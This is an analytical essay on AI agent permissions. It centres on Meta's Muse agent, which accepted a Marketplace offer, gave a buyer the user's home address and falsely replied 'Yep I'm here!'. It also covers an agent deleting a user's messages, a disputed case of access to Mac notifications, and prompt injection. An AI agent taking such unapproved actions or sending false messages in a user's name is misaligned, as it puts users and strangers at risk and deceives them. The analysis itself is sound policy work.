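Meta launched a personal agent called Muse in September 2026. Later that month, Matt Robb, a consumer technology reviewer in Toronto, let it handle his Facebook Marketplace listings, including one for a computer keyboard. Grantham-Philips (2026) reports in *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* that Muse accepted an offer and gave the buyer Robb's home address, all without his knowledge.

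The buyer reached Robb's building at about 9:15 p.m. and sent several messages. Robb didn't know anyone was coming. At 9:27 Muse replied from Robb's account, "Yep I'm here!", and at 9:38 the buyer left and gave Robb a negative rating. These details come from Muse's message to Robb, quoted in *Meta’s Muse shared a user’s address with a Marketplace buyer, he says* (Constantin, 2026).

Meta and Robb at first seemed to disagree about whether Muse had asked for permission. David Singleton, who works on Muse, said Meta had investigated similar reports and consistently found that Muse followed direct instructions and asked correctly. Robb answered that Muse hadn't asked him about this sale until the buyer had arrived.

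By October the explanation was clearer. Robb had chosen "always allow" when he first gave Muse access to his Marketplace profile. According to the updated story carried by KSL, the profile contained his pickup address, which he had supplied as part of a template for replying to buyers. He had thought Muse would still check with him before sharing the address or accepting an offer.

So Muse had permission to give out the address, and sending it to a buyer after agreeing a sale was close to what the template was for. The case is therefore a less clear example of overreach than the early reports suggested. The message saying Robb was at home is harder to excuse, because it was false. Muse also seems to have suggested that he would take $100 less than his minimum price for another item, which Meta acknowledged was an error.

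Robb could apparently have given Muse narrower permissions. In Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), Meta describes a separate system, Sentinel, that decides whether each action goes ahead, stops or needs the user's approval. Users can grant read and write access separately, and can limit a permission to one task, transaction or period. If Robb had let Muse answer questions about the keyboard but required approval for a sale, he would have seen the price and the pickup before the buyer set out. He had good reason to look at an approval request, because he considered the price too low and wasn't at home to hand over the keyboard.

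However, he had given Muse the job to avoid haggling, and a prompt for every message would have defeated the purpose. Meta's executives told Axios that they worried about people approving frequent requests by reflex, so Muse asks for approval mainly before sensitive actions. That aim seems reasonable, but arranging for a stranger to come to someone's home is surely sensitive, and a standing permission given at setup was enough to allow it.

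Robb's case is relevant because he made one broad decision before he knew what the agent would say, or to whom. A user who gives an agent standing permission to answer email is in the same position. However, Muse and Marketplace both belong to Meta, so this wasn't a third-party OAuth grant, and nobody was reading Robb's email.

### A dispute over whether anyone granted access

Another report about Muse concerns access that the user says he never gave. Jason Aten, a columnist for Inc., wrote that Muse had watched the notifications on his Mac, including those from Apple's Messages app. Meta's spokesperson Andy Stone replied that the integration was "entirely opt-in". Users had to turn on a Mac setting called Full Disk Access and also connect Messages in Muse. Grantham-Philips reports that Aten said he hadn't granted those permissions.

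Stone described how the product should work, which doesn't rule out a fault. Aten's account is direct evidence, but people often misremember what they have approved, as Balash and colleagues found with Google accounts. A record of the settings on Aten's Mac at the time would be much better evidence than either statement.

Apple seems to think the problem is wider than one dispute. In early October it announced new Mac controls, because agents were reaching mail, messages and browsing history without users' "full knowledge and understanding". It didn't name Muse or any other agent.

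### Which remedy fits which failure

A runtime prompt covers only actions that have to pass through it, which excludes those of a thief using the agent's token. Setting every action to "ask" therefore doesn't limit what a thief could do with the same grant. To limit that, the user would have to refuse scopes or revoke the access altogether.

Better security at the agent's maker has the opposite limitation. Preventing the break-in at Context AI would have made its users' tokens safer, but the same precautions would not have kept Yue's messages from being deleted. Narrow access helps in both situations, but only when the task allows it. Yue's agent could have done its job without permission to delete, whereas Muse had to be able to write to buyers to sell a keyboard.

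Research on agent permissions has concentrated on the agent's behaviour. Of the 21 proposals that Michael and Roesner reviewed, ten were meant to protect users from a non-malicious agent that makes mistakes or is misled by prompt injection. Only one treated the agent's provider or platform as a possible adversary, and six specified no threat. The imbalance is understandable, since OAuth security already has its own specialists, but a person who connects an agent accepts risks from both the agent and its provider in a single approval.

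The two kinds of failure also differ in how easily someone can stop them. Google could shut down the fake app for all its users at once because every victim had approved the same app, and it did the same thing in each account. Vercel could publish the identifier of Context AI's app so that other companies could look for it. But when a legitimate agent deletes the wrong messages in one person's inbox, it is an authorised program using a permission it holds, so the user may be the only one who can tell that something is wrong. Even after noticing, Yue had to get to her computer to stop the agent.

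Prompt injection has features of both. An outsider uses the grant, as a thief does, but by influencing the agent's choices instead of taking its token. The agent still has to carry out the action, so a runtime prompt could help. None of the reports above attributes the harm to prompt injection. Muse needed no trick to give out Robb's address, since he said it did so "when the guy asked".

In most of these cases, some of the people affected had never approved anything. The fake Google Docs app sent its invitation to victims' contacts, the Vercel break-in exposed customers' settings, and Robb's buyer made a wasted trip. Veronica Rivera, who studies security and privacy at Georgia Tech, told Grantham-Philips that an agent reading someone's inbox also reads what friends and family sent. Only the account holder responds to the consent screen, and they may have little reason to think about the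 others.

Withdrawing access afterwards is only a partial remedy. Robb disconnected Muse from most of his apps, but the buyer already knew where Robb lived. Ebrahim Bagheri of the University of Toronto similarly said there is "no taking back" what an agent has already read.

### Why incidents don't give a rate

These cases show that certain failures can happen, and some show how. They can't show how often, because nobody has counted the grants that caused no trouble. If one in a hundred people who let Muse sell something had found a stranger outside, most people would consider the risk unacceptable, but they would see it very differently if it were one in a million. Downloads of Muse rose quickly after its launch, but they don't show how many people gave it a Marketplace account, let alone permission to accept offers.

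Google's 0.1% is the closest figure to an approval rate, but it compares the people affected with all Google users, most of whom may never have received the email. Measuring how readily people approved the fake app would also require the number who saw the consent screen and refused.

The press also reports some incidents much more readily than others. Fortune (2026) noted that Yue had only a modest social media following, yet she became the most talked-about person at Meta for a day. A safety researcher losing control of an agent is more newsworthy than an accountant losing the same messages. Robb reviews technology for a living and had an audience for his complaint. If either had been less visible, the same incident could have gone unreported.

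Some harm goes unreported because nobody notices it. An intruder is hard to miss, but a private detail in an otherwise good email is easy to overlook, as Zhang and colleagues found. Companies that are breached often hire investigators and notify customers, whereas someone whose agent has sent a tactless message may just apologise. The number of published cases is therefore a poor guide to whether stolen grants or agents' mistakes are more common.

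Details can also change as others repeat a story. Axios later wrote that Yue's agent had deleted files from her Mac, but her own post was about her inbox. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, is an AI-generated summary. Such collections help people find cases, but anyone who wants to know which permission failed has to go back to what the user and the company said.

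The companies could provide much better evidence. Singleton's remark implies that Meta had already investigated several complaints like Robb's, and it should have records of how many sales Muse had completed by then, how many had needed approval, and how many users had complained. Google could report how often Gmail users restore messages that a connected agent has moved to the trash. A restored message isn't always the result of an agent's mistake, but the figure would include people who never posted about the problem.
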